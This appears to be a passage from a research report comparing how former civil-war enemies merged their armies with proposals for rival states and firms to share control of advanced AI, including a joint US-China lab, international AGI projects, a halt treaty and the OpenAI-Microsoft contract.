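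Roessler's argument implies another source of selection bias. If rulers exclude the groups most likely to fight, the groups that share power will be unusually peaceful, and power-sharing will look more effective at keeping peace than it is. If rulers instead include threatening groups to prevent them from rebelling, power-sharing will look less effective than it is. Wucherpfennig built a model in which both can happen.

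In the model, a group could win a rebellion with probability p at a cost of c, so fighting is worth p − c. The government may exclude the group or offer it a share x of power. The group discounts this share by k, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far courts, parliaments or other institutions keep the government from taking the share back. The group accepts if

kx ≥ p − c.

A weak group, for which p is less than c, will not rebel even if it gets nothing, so the government has no need to include it. Now suppose p is 0.5, c is 0.1 and the government offers the group half of all power. Fighting is worth p minus c, or 0.4. If the promise is fully credible, the offer is worth 0.5 and the group accepts. If k is only 0.6, the offer is worth 0.3 and the group fights. The group accepts this offer only if k is at least 0.8.

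Wucherpfennig then tested the argument on 853 ethnic groups from 1946 to 2017. The data record whether groups held real executive power, including senior army posts, and not just whether an agreement promised it. Of the 29,734 yearly observations, 10,644 involve power-sharing. The data also include 221 outbreaks of conflict. The statistical model estimated the government's decision to share power together with the group's decision to fight, to account for the government's expectations.

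In countries with strong institutions, the stronger a group was, the more likely the government was to share power with it. In countries with weak institutions, this held only until the group was about as strong as the government and each could threaten the other. Beyond that point, power-sharing became less likely, as Roessler's argument would predict. After accounting for how governments chose when to share power, Wucherpfennig found that power-sharing reduced civil conflict on average and that critics of power-sharing had overstated their case.

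This correction depends on the model being right, and some of its measures are rough. The model uses a group's share of the population to estimate both its strength and how much power it would receive, although a small group may have a powerful army. The test is also more informative about rebellions than about coups, because it counts a coup only if at least 25 people died in battle. A bloodless takeover by a partner in government therefore does not count against power-sharing.

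Research on coups gives reason to worry about that omission. Civil War Paths' *Power-sharing and the risks of coups in post-conflict settings* cites a finding by Peter White that the risk of a coup doubles in the year after a civil war peace agreement. The danger can come from the old army as well as from newly included rebels. In Sierra Leone, a military coup in 1997 derailed negotiations with the rebels. In Nepal, the army chief publicly refused to integrate Maoist fighters after the 2006 agreement. When his refusal failed, the army recruited more non-Maoist soldiers to offset them.

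## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Statistical studies cover many settlements but record only a few facts about each. The political scientists Ronald Krebs and Roy Licklider instead compared eleven merged armies in detail: those of Bosnia, Burundi, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Lebanon, Mozambique, the Philippines, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, South Africa, Zimbabwe, and Sudan after 1972. Specialists had already studied all eleven for *New Armies from Old* (2014), a book Licklider edited.

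### How deeply the armies merged

In *Misplaced Faith in Military Integration after Civil War*, Krebs and Licklider (2016) judge the depth of a merger by three criteria. A merger is broad if soldiers come from all sides rather than overwhelmingly from one. Its units are mixed if commanders assign soldiers by qualification rather than by community or wartime loyalty. Its officer corps is mixed if no group dominates the highest commands.

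An army can be mixed in one way but not in another. Bosnia divides its army's top posts among three peoples, but its infantry battalions follow ethnic lines. *How Unique Is South African Military Integration?* (Licklider, 2015) describes Rwanda's army as majority Hutu but controlled at the top by Tutsi. Lebanon's army looks deeply merged if you count religious communities, but much less so if you count former militiamen, since few joined.

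Krebs and Licklider sort the cases into three groups. Mergers were shallow in the Philippines, Rwanda, Sudan and Zimbabwe, and serious violence resumed in all four. Bosnia, Congo, Sierra Leone and South Africa had mixed levels of integration and fairly durable peace. Burundi, Lebanon and Mozambique had deep mergers and also stayed fairly peaceful. These judgments date from early 2015, a few months before Burundi's coup attempt.

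Deeper mergers were therefore closely associated with peace. New violence followed all four shallow mergers and none of the other seven. Only one of the 330 ways to pick four countries out of eleven gives that exact match, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the line between "shallow" and "mixed" is blurred, because Krebs and Licklider describe integration in the mixed cases as typically shallow too. If Bosnia and Congo count as shallow, new violence followed four of six shallow mergers and none of the other five. Chance would put all four failures among those six countries in 15 of the 330 combinations, or about 5 percent.

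### Five ways a merged army might keep the peace

Krebs and Licklider accept that merging armies correlates with peace but doubt that it causes peace. Licklider first expected mergers to be difficult but useful, and came to believe the opposite.

Licklider's project considered five ways in which a merger might prevent war. Agreeing to merge may be a credible sign that leaders want peace, because it requires sacrifices from them. The new army may protect leaders, and perhaps ordinary people, while they settle other disputes. It may employ veterans whom opponents of the peace could otherwise recruit. The sight of former enemies serving together may make the new state more legitimate and encourage civilians to cooperate. Finally, successful negotiations over the army may build trust that helps with other issues.

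The project asked each case-study author whether they had observed these effects. Licklider reported for Sustainable Security that only the symbolic effect, perhaps the hardest to observe, received even a few positive answers.

Several cases show why the effects might be small. Lebanon's merger gave jobs to few militiamen, and in 2008 the army could not protect the government's supporters from Hezbollah. Bosnia's leaders merged their armies but then failed to agree on political reform, so any trust they had gained did not extend to politics. But Lebanese of all communities trust their army more than their state, which fits the symbolic effect.

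Still, asking specialists what they noticed is a rough test. Cyrus Samii, who wrote the project's study of Burundi, needed a survey with an unusual design to discover that serving in the mixed army reduced prejudice. That effect was not among the five, and an observer could easily have missed it.

### Do political conditions explain both the merger and the peace?

Krebs and Licklider argue that the conditions under which a war ends determine both how far the armies merge and how long peace lasts. In the Philippines, the Moro National Liberation Front made peace because it was losing. Its weakness let the government keep the merger shallow and let the Moro Islamic Liberation Front take over the rebellion and continue the war. In Burundi and Mozambique, stalemate and exhaustion made both sides want peace, which also made it easier for them to share an army.

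This explanation fits several cases well, but "conditions" is a broad term. Krebs and Licklider use it to cover interests, institutions, ideas and historical structures, and a researcher who already knows that war returned will always find something unfavorable among them. A proper test would rate the conditions when the parties signed, before anyone knew the outcome. Sudan would be a difficult case for such a test, since peace lasted eleven years and then failed largely because of decisions Nimeiri made long after signing.

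Licklider acknowledges that the eleven cases are not a random selection, and all of them involved a merger. Comparing them can show whether deep mergers did better than shallow ones, but not what would have happened without any merger. Eleven cases are also too few to hold political conditions constant. That would require some countries with good conditions and shallow mergers, and others with bad conditions and deep mergers. Bosnia and Congo come closest to combining good conditions with a shallow merger, and no case clearly combines bad conditions with a deep one.

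### A smaller effect

Merging armies might keep a political crisis from becoming a war, even if it cannot prevent the crisis. The political scientist Nina Wilén argued in Good Authority that mergers can hold off violence for a while and give mediators time to find a solution, but are very unlikely to produce stable peace by themselves. Wilén, Birantamije and Ambrosetti (2017), in *The Burundian army's trajectory to professionalization and depoliticization, and back again*, apply this to the crisis that began in 2015. They think a collapse of Burundi's army would almost certainly have led to civil war, so its unity saved lives, even though soldiers also took part in abuses against the government's opponents.

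Comparing Burundi with South Sudan supports this argument. Both countries had a merged army when politicians began to fight over the leadership. South Sudan had integrated armed groups as whole units, which let those units follow their officers into rebellion in 2013. In Burundi, where recruits joined individually, the crisis of 2015 divided the former rebels, and soldiers deserted in small numbers.

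The two cases differed in more than how their armies merged. Security forces in Juba killed Nuer civilians, which gave Nuer soldiers a strong reason to rebel, while Burundi's soldiers could look forward to well-paid service in Somalia. Krebs and Licklider could also argue that bloc integration was a result of distrust. The comparison is still the best evidence in these cases that the form of a merger matters, though it suggests that the form affects how far a conflict spreads rather than whether one begins.

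Melcher's *Rethinking DDR*, which draws on Angola and Mozambique, is more optimistic. It argues that negotiators can design mergers that work if they offer fighters on all sides the same choice between civilian life and the new army, with equal pay and chances of promotion. Treating the sides equally sometimes requires giving one of them more help. Mozambique's Renamo rebels arrived at the assembly camps with few supplies after years of guerrilla war, so UN peacekeepers gave them more than they gave government soldiers. In Angola, poor preparation for the rainy season made desertion more likely.

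This is sensible advice for preventing mutinies, but a mutiny does not always lead to civil war, as the walkouts from South Africa's camps showed. Licklider suggests that recruits in the eleven mergers seldom attacked one another because nearly all had volunteered, knowing they would serve with former enemies. In Congo, by contrast, different components of the supposedly national army clashed regularly between 2002 and 2006, according to the Wilson Center.

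### Mergers that made a settlement possible

Promising to merge the armies could also help by making the parties more likely to sign a settlement. Suppose 100 wars are under way. Without the promise, the parties settle 20 of them, and 12 of those settlements last. With it, they settle 60, and 36 last. The success rate is 60 percent either way, so a researcher who compares only signed settlements will conclude that merging makes no difference, even though the promise tripled the number of lasting settlements from 12 to 36.

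Burundi probably comes closest to this example. Wilén and colleagues write that by the end of the war, the demand for a new, representative army was the most important factor in the search for peace. Licklider thinks outsiders should not promote mergers, except in wars like Burundi's, where control of the army is a central issue and the parties themselves want a merger.

Other cases count against the argument. Bosnia's leaders made peace in 1995 and Sudan's in 2005 while keeping their main armies separate. In Sudan in 2023, the demand for a merger helped prevent a settlement. Congo's warlords did insist on terms for the army before they would settle, but they wanted a weak merger that would not interfere with their businesses. International mediation is the best predictor of a merger, according to research by Caroline Hartzell that Krebs and Licklider describe in Good Authority. Outsiders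 played a decisive part in five of the eleven mergers and a major part in three more. Some parties may therefore have accepted a merger because mediators proposed it, rather than because they needed one to make peace.

### The settlements compared

The table covers Lebanon, Bosnia, South Africa, Burundi and Sudan's first settlement. It also covers South Sudan, Syria and Sudan's later settlements, where mergers failed or never took place. These additions are not among the eleven cases.

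| Settlement | Residual forces | Decision rule | Guarantor | Balance of strength | Joint force in the central dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, since 1990 | Hezbollah | Cabinet, two-thirds vote on major issues | Syria until 2005 | Hezbollah strong enough to deter the army | Stayed out | Army intact, deadlock over Hezbollah's weapons |
| Bosnia, since 1995 | Separate armies until 2006 | Consensus of three presidents | NATO, then EUFOR | Foreign troops able to deter all sides | Stayed out | Joint control with frequent deadlock |
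| South Africa, since 1994 | None of importance | Elected government | None | Old army stronger in weapons, ANC in votes | Stayed out after a failed trial in 1994 | Absorption by the majority's government |
| Burundi, since 2004 | Ruling party's network in police and intelligence | President alone, with ethnic quotas | African Union and UN troops at first | Ruling party gained steadily | Neutral at first, then divided over a coup | Absorption by the ruling party |
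| Sudan, 1972–1983 | Southern battalions | President alone | Haile Selassie until 1974 | Government stronger | Attacked its own southern battalion | War |
| Sudan, 2005–2011 | Two complete armies | Each side commanded its own | None able to enforce the deal | Each side able to defend itself | Joint units fought each other locally | Separation, with war in two border states |
| South Sudan, 2006–2013 | President's own recruits, militia units inside the army | President alone | None | President controlled the oil money | Split | War |
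| South Sudan, 2015–2016 | Both sides' armies | Separate commands | UN troops who did not separate the sides | President far stronger in the capital | No joint force yet | War |
| South Sudan, since 2018 | Both sides' best troops | Command posts split 60–40 | None neutral | President gained steadily | Hardly deployed | Deadlock, then collapse in 2025 |
| Sudan, 2019–2023 | Rapid Support Forces | Two generals, no agreed way to settle disputes | None | Fairly even | No joint force yet | War |
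| Syria, since 2025 | SDF until 2026 | President alone | United States, which changed sides | Government gained suddenly | SDF fought the army before merging | Absorption after a short war |

### Patterns and exceptions

In every case that ended in war, at least two leaders had troops who would follow them against the rest of the army. This is partly true by definition, since a war requires two armed sides. But loyal troops also seem to have mattered in Burundi, where dissident officers wanted to fight but could not take large units with them. Such troops make war possible, but their leaders still need a reason to start one. Rivals also kept their forces in some settlements where the civil war did not resume, as in Lebanon, in Bosnia before 2006 and between Sudan's two main armies after 2005.

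Giving a militia official status may increase the danger. Koren and Mukherjee (2022), in *Integrated Militias Can Increase the Risk of Civil War Renewal*, studied 160 organizations that had fought for the government, across 144 postwar periods. Their model predicts that conflict resumes within 12 years in 94 percent of cases where such groups joined the security forces, and in 45 percent where they did not. They argue that regular officers resent the newcomers and keep them out of important posts, while the newcomers gain better weapons and stay loyal to their old commanders.

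Koren and Mukherjee count a conflict as renewed after only 25 combatant deaths, and governments may bring militias into the security forces because they expect more fighting. The definition of integration also includes turning a whole militia into a separate official force, as Bashir did with the Rapid Support Forces, so the result does not show that mixing militiamen individually into the army would be as dangerous. Renewed conflict was less common when militias were given a political role instead (43 percent compared with 64), but this difference was not statistically significant.

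The balance of strength between the two sides does not distinguish the peaceful cases from the others. Sudan's armies could deter each other after 2005, but two fairly evenly matched forces there went to war in 2023. South Africa's old army was much stronger than the guerrillas and accepted a government led by the guerrillas' party, while the stronger side in South Sudan drove its rival out of the capital.

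Changes in the balance matter more. Fighting broke out when southern Sudanese soldiers were about to lose their local bases in 1983, when SPLA fighters in two border states had to disarm or leave in 2011, and when the Rapid Support Forces and the SDF faced demands to give up their independence. South Africa's white rulers and the Bosnian Serbs gave up their own forces peacefully. The white rulers had temporary guarantees, while the Serbs had a veto and foreign troops made resistance hopeless. So a faction can accept the loss of its army if it gets other protection or has no chance of winning. South Sudan's 2013 war does not fit this pattern, because it began as a leadership contest with no deadline for a merger.

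Guarantors helped most in Bosnia, where they have stayed for three decades. South Africa is the clearest case of managing without one, though there the passage of time favored the ANC. Elsewhere guarantors lost power, left or preferred one side, and UN troops in Juba did not intervene. A guarantor's role is also easy to overlook. Licklider finds almost no outside involvement in Lebanon's army merger, but Syrian troops protected the settlement that made it possible.

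Joint armies have mostly stayed together when leaders kept them out of the dispute that divided the country, as in Lebanon, Bosnia and South Africa. Sudan's first merger, by contrast, failed when the army attacked one of its own battalions. Soldiers in merged armies have sometimes fought their own community. Licklider reports that the armies of Rwanda, Burundi, Sierra Leone and the Philippines all did so successfully, as Lebanon's did against Sunni militants. But these cases don't show how soldiers would behave against a force that their community's main leaders support, a situation Lebanon's commanders have avoided.

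### Four different outcomes

Most studies count a settlement as a success if war does not return, but peace can leave the people who shared the army in very different positions. To distinguish these outcomes, we can ask whether each side can still prevent the other from using the army against it, and whether the army can still act when the country needs it.

Under lasting joint control, the answer to both questions is yes, but none of these cases fully qualifies. Bosnia comes closest, because its army trains, recruits and works with EUFOR under a command that none of the country's peoples controls alone. But the dispute over its helicopters showed that one politician can stop the army from acting. South Africa had something like joint control for a few years.

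Absorption leaves an army that can act but that only one side controls. South Africa's majority took over gradually through elections and retirements, and Syria's government did so by force. Burundi's case is harder to recognize because the quotas remained in place. Vandeginste and Raffoul (2023) describe how the ruling party made them much less meaningful. Tutsi held 40 percent of the seats in the National Assembly, enough to block any decision as long as decisions needed a two-thirds majority. But the ruling party divided and co-opted the main Tutsi-supported party, filled seats with its own Tutsi members, and after a court ruling in 2008 could remove members who disobeyed. By the time the 2018 constitution abolished the two-thirds rule, the Tutsi members could no longer safely use their veto, and an informal group of generals, all Hutu former rebels, was making the real decisions.

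Burundi has nevertheless had no large-scale ethnic violence since 2005. Absorption can therefore be peaceful, and even an effective merged army can support it. In *From Foe to Friend?* (2016), which compares Burundi, Rwanda and Congo, Wilén concludes that an army capable of major operations does not necessarily help build peace if its relationship with the government is undemocratic. An army that obeys one ruler may prevent war but leave that ruler's former enemies unprotected.

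In a deadlock, the two sides can each protect themselves but cannot act together on the issue that divides them. Lebanon is deadlocked in this way over Hezbollah's weapons. Deadlock protects the weaker side only as long as the balance of power behind it lasts. In South Sudan, that balance shifted toward Kiir while the planned unified army had mostly not been formed, and the promise of a share of the command posts did not protect Machar from arrest in 2025.

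## Proposals for rival states or firms to share one AI capability

Most plans for sharing AI concern a system that nobody has built yet, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), whereas former enemies who merge their armies share something that already exists. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the term AGI for AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than humans can. People who propose sharing AGI expect it to be a decisive capability or to lead quickly to one.

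Custody is also a different problem for AI. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough specialized chips can run it. A plan therefore has to settle who holds the weights and who holds the chips, and these can be different parties.

### One laboratory, two national models

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that a country losing a race for a decisive military technology has reason to attack before its rival wins, a danger much like the one Fearon described. They consider disarmament a poor remedy because states that gave up AI would also lose its medical and economic benefits, whereas states that gave up nuclear missiles could spend the money on other things.

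The country with the leading AI model could easily give up its advantage at any time by sharing a copy, since copying a model costs almost nothing. But neither country could trust the other to do this, because the leader might build a better model in secret and share an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two governments to back a single laboratory and make it the best in the world. As long as the laboratory stayed ahead, each country would know that it had access to the most advanced AI.

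The United States and China would create a joint laboratory by merging a leading laboratory from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would channel their AI investment into it. Its researchers would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally. A country with a ten-thousandth of its rival's computing power could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies, so access to the same model would be worth little to it.

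The plan combines a merger with power-dividing. Researchers from both countries would work in one organization, but each country would have its own version of the model and its own computing power. Goldstein and Salib do not say how the governments would vote, where the weights would be stored, who could halt training or how a country could leave. Because each country would have its own model and computing power, a departing country could probably keep using them, but it would lose access to the laboratory's next model.

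The joint laboratory also solves the problem of trust only if neither country has a better project elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib rely on high pay, good colleagues and the world's largest stock of computing power to keep it ahead. A secret national project would be equivalent to a residual force, and the plan includes no inspections to find one.

### MacAskill's international project

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes a project led by the United States and its allies. He gives far more detail than Goldstein and Salib, including a draft treaty, though he expects many of the details to be wrong. He models the project on Intelsat, an international consortium that built a satellite network. Its member countries were shareholders whose votes depended on how much they invested in the system and used it (Bostrom, *Open Global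 Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, 2025).

The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later, but MacAskill presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

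The project would own its models and hire one or more companies to build them. Members would stop training the most advanced models on their own. The draft treaty requires the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations counted to measure a run's size. Countries outside the project that also refrained from such training would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that did not refrain would lose all AI-related trade.

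The United States would own 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that kept to the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Shareholders would vote in proportion to their shares, except for companies, which could own shares but not vote.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, including decisions about what values to train into a model, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. The other shareholders have at most 48 percent, so they could not pass a major decision without the United States, which would need nearly 15 percentage points from them. MacAskill's main proposal also requires six of the nine founders to agree, so any four founders could block a major decision, however few shares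 they owned.

The draft treaty omits this separate vote of the founders. Without it, if other countries bought the 23 percent on offer, they and the United States could outvote the eight other founders by 75 to 15. If companies bought all of those shares instead and the votes attached to them lapsed, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, which would be enough to make even major decisions alone.

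### Who may use the model and who can

MacAskill adds two technical safeguards meant to stop the United States from seizing the project after it succeeds. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to decrypt them.

Cryptographers already know how to divide a key in this way. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives three parties one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). One point lies on infinitely many lines, so it does not reveal the key. Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at the key, 7. If the line is replaced by a curve that takes six points to determine, and nine founders get one point each, any six of them can recover the key.

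As a second safeguard, the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the project's data centers. The table is based on the main proposal's voting rules and on the assumption that each founder could use the switches alone.

| Action | What it requires | Could the US do it alone? | Could six other founders do it without the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | More than half of the votes | Yes | No |
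| Major decision | Two-thirds of the votes and six founders | No, but it can block one | No |
| Decrypting the weights | Six founders | No | Yes |
| Shutting down data centers | One founder | Yes | Yes |

Legal and technical control therefore differ. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 leave out the United States. If the eight smaller founders owned equal shares, such a group would have about 11 percent of the votes. Its members would have no right to deploy the model, but they could decrypt it and run it in their own data centers, since half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States. The United States would have to use the kill switches to stop them.

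The designers could remove this mismatch by making the American part of the key indispensable. But then the other founders could not use the model if the United States broke the agreement, which is the danger MacAskill wants to guard against.

The United States would have a different technical advantage, because the other half of the data centers would be on its territory, where its engineers or soldiers might disable the kill switches. The divided key is also less useful once the model is running, because a data center then needs the weights in usable form and whoever controls the building may be able to copy them.

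The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Enforcing the rules counts as a major decision, so the United States could veto any penalty against itself. The other founders would then have to rely on their parts of the key, their kill switches and their position in the chip industry. MacAskill thinks the threat to withhold chips and chipmaking machines might also help persuade the United States to join.

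### Joint control of a halt

The United States and China could also jointly oversee a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every mental task. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believe such a system could cause human extinction, drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They think the halt might have to last for decades.

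Countries would keep their existing models and chips, but the treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Chips would stay on national territory, but any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to move to a site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. A hidden cluster of that size would therefore be of little use for a banned run.

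An Executive Council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. Each country could also veto decisions of the technical body that ran the system. A similar mutual veto grounded Bosnia's army helicopters, but here disagreement would usually do less harm. If American and Chinese inspectors disagreed about a training run, it would not take place, which is the treaty's default anyway.

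The halt could still weaken if the two countries disagreed about lowering its computing limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so after one more year of such progress a developer could match it without exceeding the limit. The treaty would restrict research to prevent this. If progress continued anyway, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

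Special inspections of suspected sites also require consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. To account for this, the treaty lets each country gather its own intelligence and, as a last resort, use force. A country with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack or bomb its data centers, and the other members promise not to retaliate. No outside guarantor could easily punish the United States or China, so they would have to police each other. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips at known sites, partly because those sites are easier to attack.

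Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a country could leave with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and other countries could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. A government that intended to build it would have little reason to give notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept pursuing nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

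They suggest stronger measures that negotiators could add. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licenses. Countries could also move important equipment to third countries, which could confiscate it if the owner left the treaty.

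### A company open to investors everywhere

Bostrom, also a philosopher, proposes "open global investment" because treaties take a long time to negotiate, while company law already exists. Under this proposal, one or more ordinary companies develop AGI, and people and governments around the world buy shares. In the main example, one American company sells shares even to rival governments, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country.

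Owning shares would not necessarily bring much influence. Bostrom suggests three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and the 1,000-vote shares might go to founders and other key parties. Suppose the company has 900 one-vote shares, 90 ten-vote shares and 10 thousand-vote shares. The thousand-vote shares would earn 1 percent of the profits but have 10,000 of the 11,800 votes, or 85 percent. A country that bought 200 one-vote shares would reach the 20 percent limit on ownership and have less than 2 percent of the votes. A rival government would need to know which class of shares it could buy.

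The company would choose what to develop and sell, and the host government could forbid it. Bostrom calls this "a kind of dual veto". The government could block a reckless company, but it would need the company's cooperation to misuse AI.

The company's veto is weaker than the government's, however, because it holds only as long as the government chooses not to override it. Bostrom notes that the US government can already use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept and prioritize its orders. It could also nationalize a company that became too rich or too important to national security.

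Bostrom suggests several ways to discourage the government from seizing the company. The government could promise not to in laws and treaties, and the company could spread its data centers over several countries. Influential people at home and abroad would own shares and lose money if the government took over. Multinational companies similarly invite prominent local families to invest when they build expensive infrastructure in countries with unreliable courts.

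Foreign governments might also get a technical veto. Each would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centers, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries had keys and the data centers needed four messages, any six countries could stop them by withholding their messages, but five could not. MacAskill's kill switches, by contrast, might let a single founder stop everything.

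A shareholder could leave by selling its shares, but it would not take the model with it. As a last resort, a government could seize the data centers on its territory if the United States broke its promises. Governments could also buy shares while running their own AI projects. Bostrom accepts that foreign investment would not at present persuade America's rivals to abandon their projects, but thinks it might make those projects less urgent.

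### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft have worked together since 2019 under a contract they have repeatedly rewritten. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would keep its rights to OpenAI's technology through 2030. Developers could build OpenAI's models into their own software only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced new terms that extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032 and freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners (OpenAI, 2025). But Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. OpenAI would declare when it had, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration before the payments ended.

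Under this arrangement, OpenAI would gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. The panel made the declaration more trustworthy, but the companies soon dropped the arrangement. On February 27, 2026, they said that the definition of AGI and the process for recognizing it were unchanged. Two months later they announced that OpenAI's payments would no longer depend on its technological progress. The programmer Willison (2026) compared the two statements and concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was gone.

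Microsoft says that under the April 2026 terms it may use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud company, although they normally appear on Azure first. Neither company can halt the other's research under the announced terms.

Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*, which draws on Microsoft's annual report. OpenAI has promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

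Microsoft and OpenAI have moved from exclusive cooperation toward power-dividing, in which each can work with the other's rivals. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a cloud deal, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not sue, and the April terms then allowed OpenAI to use any cloud.

OpenAI and Microsoft both still had strong reasons to avoid a break. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. The two companies could also take a dispute to court, whereas no court could reliably enforce a similar contract between the United States and China.

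The table compares the main terms of the four proposals and the contract.

| Arrangement | Owner | Votes | Custody | Who can stop it | If a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint US-China laboratory | Backed by both governments | Not specified | One national version each, computing power split about equally | Not specified | Not specified |
| International project | Member states and investors, US 52% | By shares, with a founders' vote on major decisions | Weights divided among nine founders, half of computing power in the US | Founders with kill switches | No withdrawal clause |
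| US-China halt | Each country keeps its own AI | US and China by consensus | National sites open to inspectors | Either country, by refusing approval or using force | One year's notice, large clusters surrendered or disabled |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | By class of share | Company, with data centers in several countries | Host government, perhaps also groups of foreign governments | Sells its shares |
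| OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI's shareholders, Microsoft about 27% | Each company governs itself | OpenAI, with a license for Microsoft | Neither can stop the other | License runs through 2032, payments through 2030 |

### How joint ventures end

Companies have long owned businesses together. Joel Bleeke and David Ernst, consultants at McKinsey, studied 49 international alliances for *The Way to Win in Cross-Border Alliances* (1991). Alliances with evenly split ownership succeeded more often than those with a majority owner. But in most of the alliances that had ended, one partner had bought the business. In *Is Your Strategic Alliance Really a Sale?* (1995), Bleeke and Ernst reported that the median alliance lasted about seven years and that nearly 80 percent of joint ventures ended in a sale by one of the partners.

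Peter Killing found in *How to Make a Global Joint Venture Work* (1982) that ventures run mainly by one parent company did better than those run by both parents. This is compatible with Bleeke and Ernst's result, since two companies can own equal shares while one of them manages the business.

Success can also end a joint venture. In *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire* (1991), Bruce Kogut found that in manufacturing joint ventures in the United States, one partner was more likely to buy out the other when the market grew unexpectedly. An unexpected decline did not make the partners more likely to dissolve the venture. Kogut compares a joint venture to an option to buy the whole business later if it turns out to be valuable.

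These studies cover ordinary businesses from several decades ago, and the seven-year figure is not specific to equally owned ventures. A buyout is also a peaceful form of absorption, because the seller is paid and can go on to other business. A state that sold its share of a decisive AI capability would have to trust the buyer not to use that capability against it.

### The antitrust suit of September 2026

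Competing firms may break the law just by agreeing to slow down together. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development and strengthening safety measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued all four firms in a federal court in California (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

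The plaintiffs say the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their case, as Huamani describes it, rests largely on an essay and public replies to it, so the companies can argue that they expressed similar opinions without making an agreement.

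Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss certain safety questions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think companies needed to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to AI companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency to regulate them.

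Bostrom's single-company version would go much further than a joint slowdown, because the company could buy its competitors. Bostrom therefore includes the possibility that the US government would waive antitrust enforcement. American firms that want to pool their most advanced AI would probably need a similar waiver, which would give the government a say in the terms.

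## Which findings carry over from armies to AI

A decisive AI capability would resemble an army in that a party with sole control of it could ignore any agreement to share it. But people store, copy and command AI models very differently from armies, so some findings from civil wars carry over better than others. Published work on AI and conflict mostly applies Fearon's theory of bargaining between states and rarely discusses merged armies. The inferences from particular civil wars to AI are therefore this report's own extrapolations unless they are credited to a named author.

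### Secret projects as residual forces

In every civil war settlement that ended in war, at least two leaders had troops who would follow them against the rest of the army. The closest counterpart in AI is a project that a country or firm runs outside the joint project, especially in secret. Goldstein and Salib want their joint laboratory to remove this danger.

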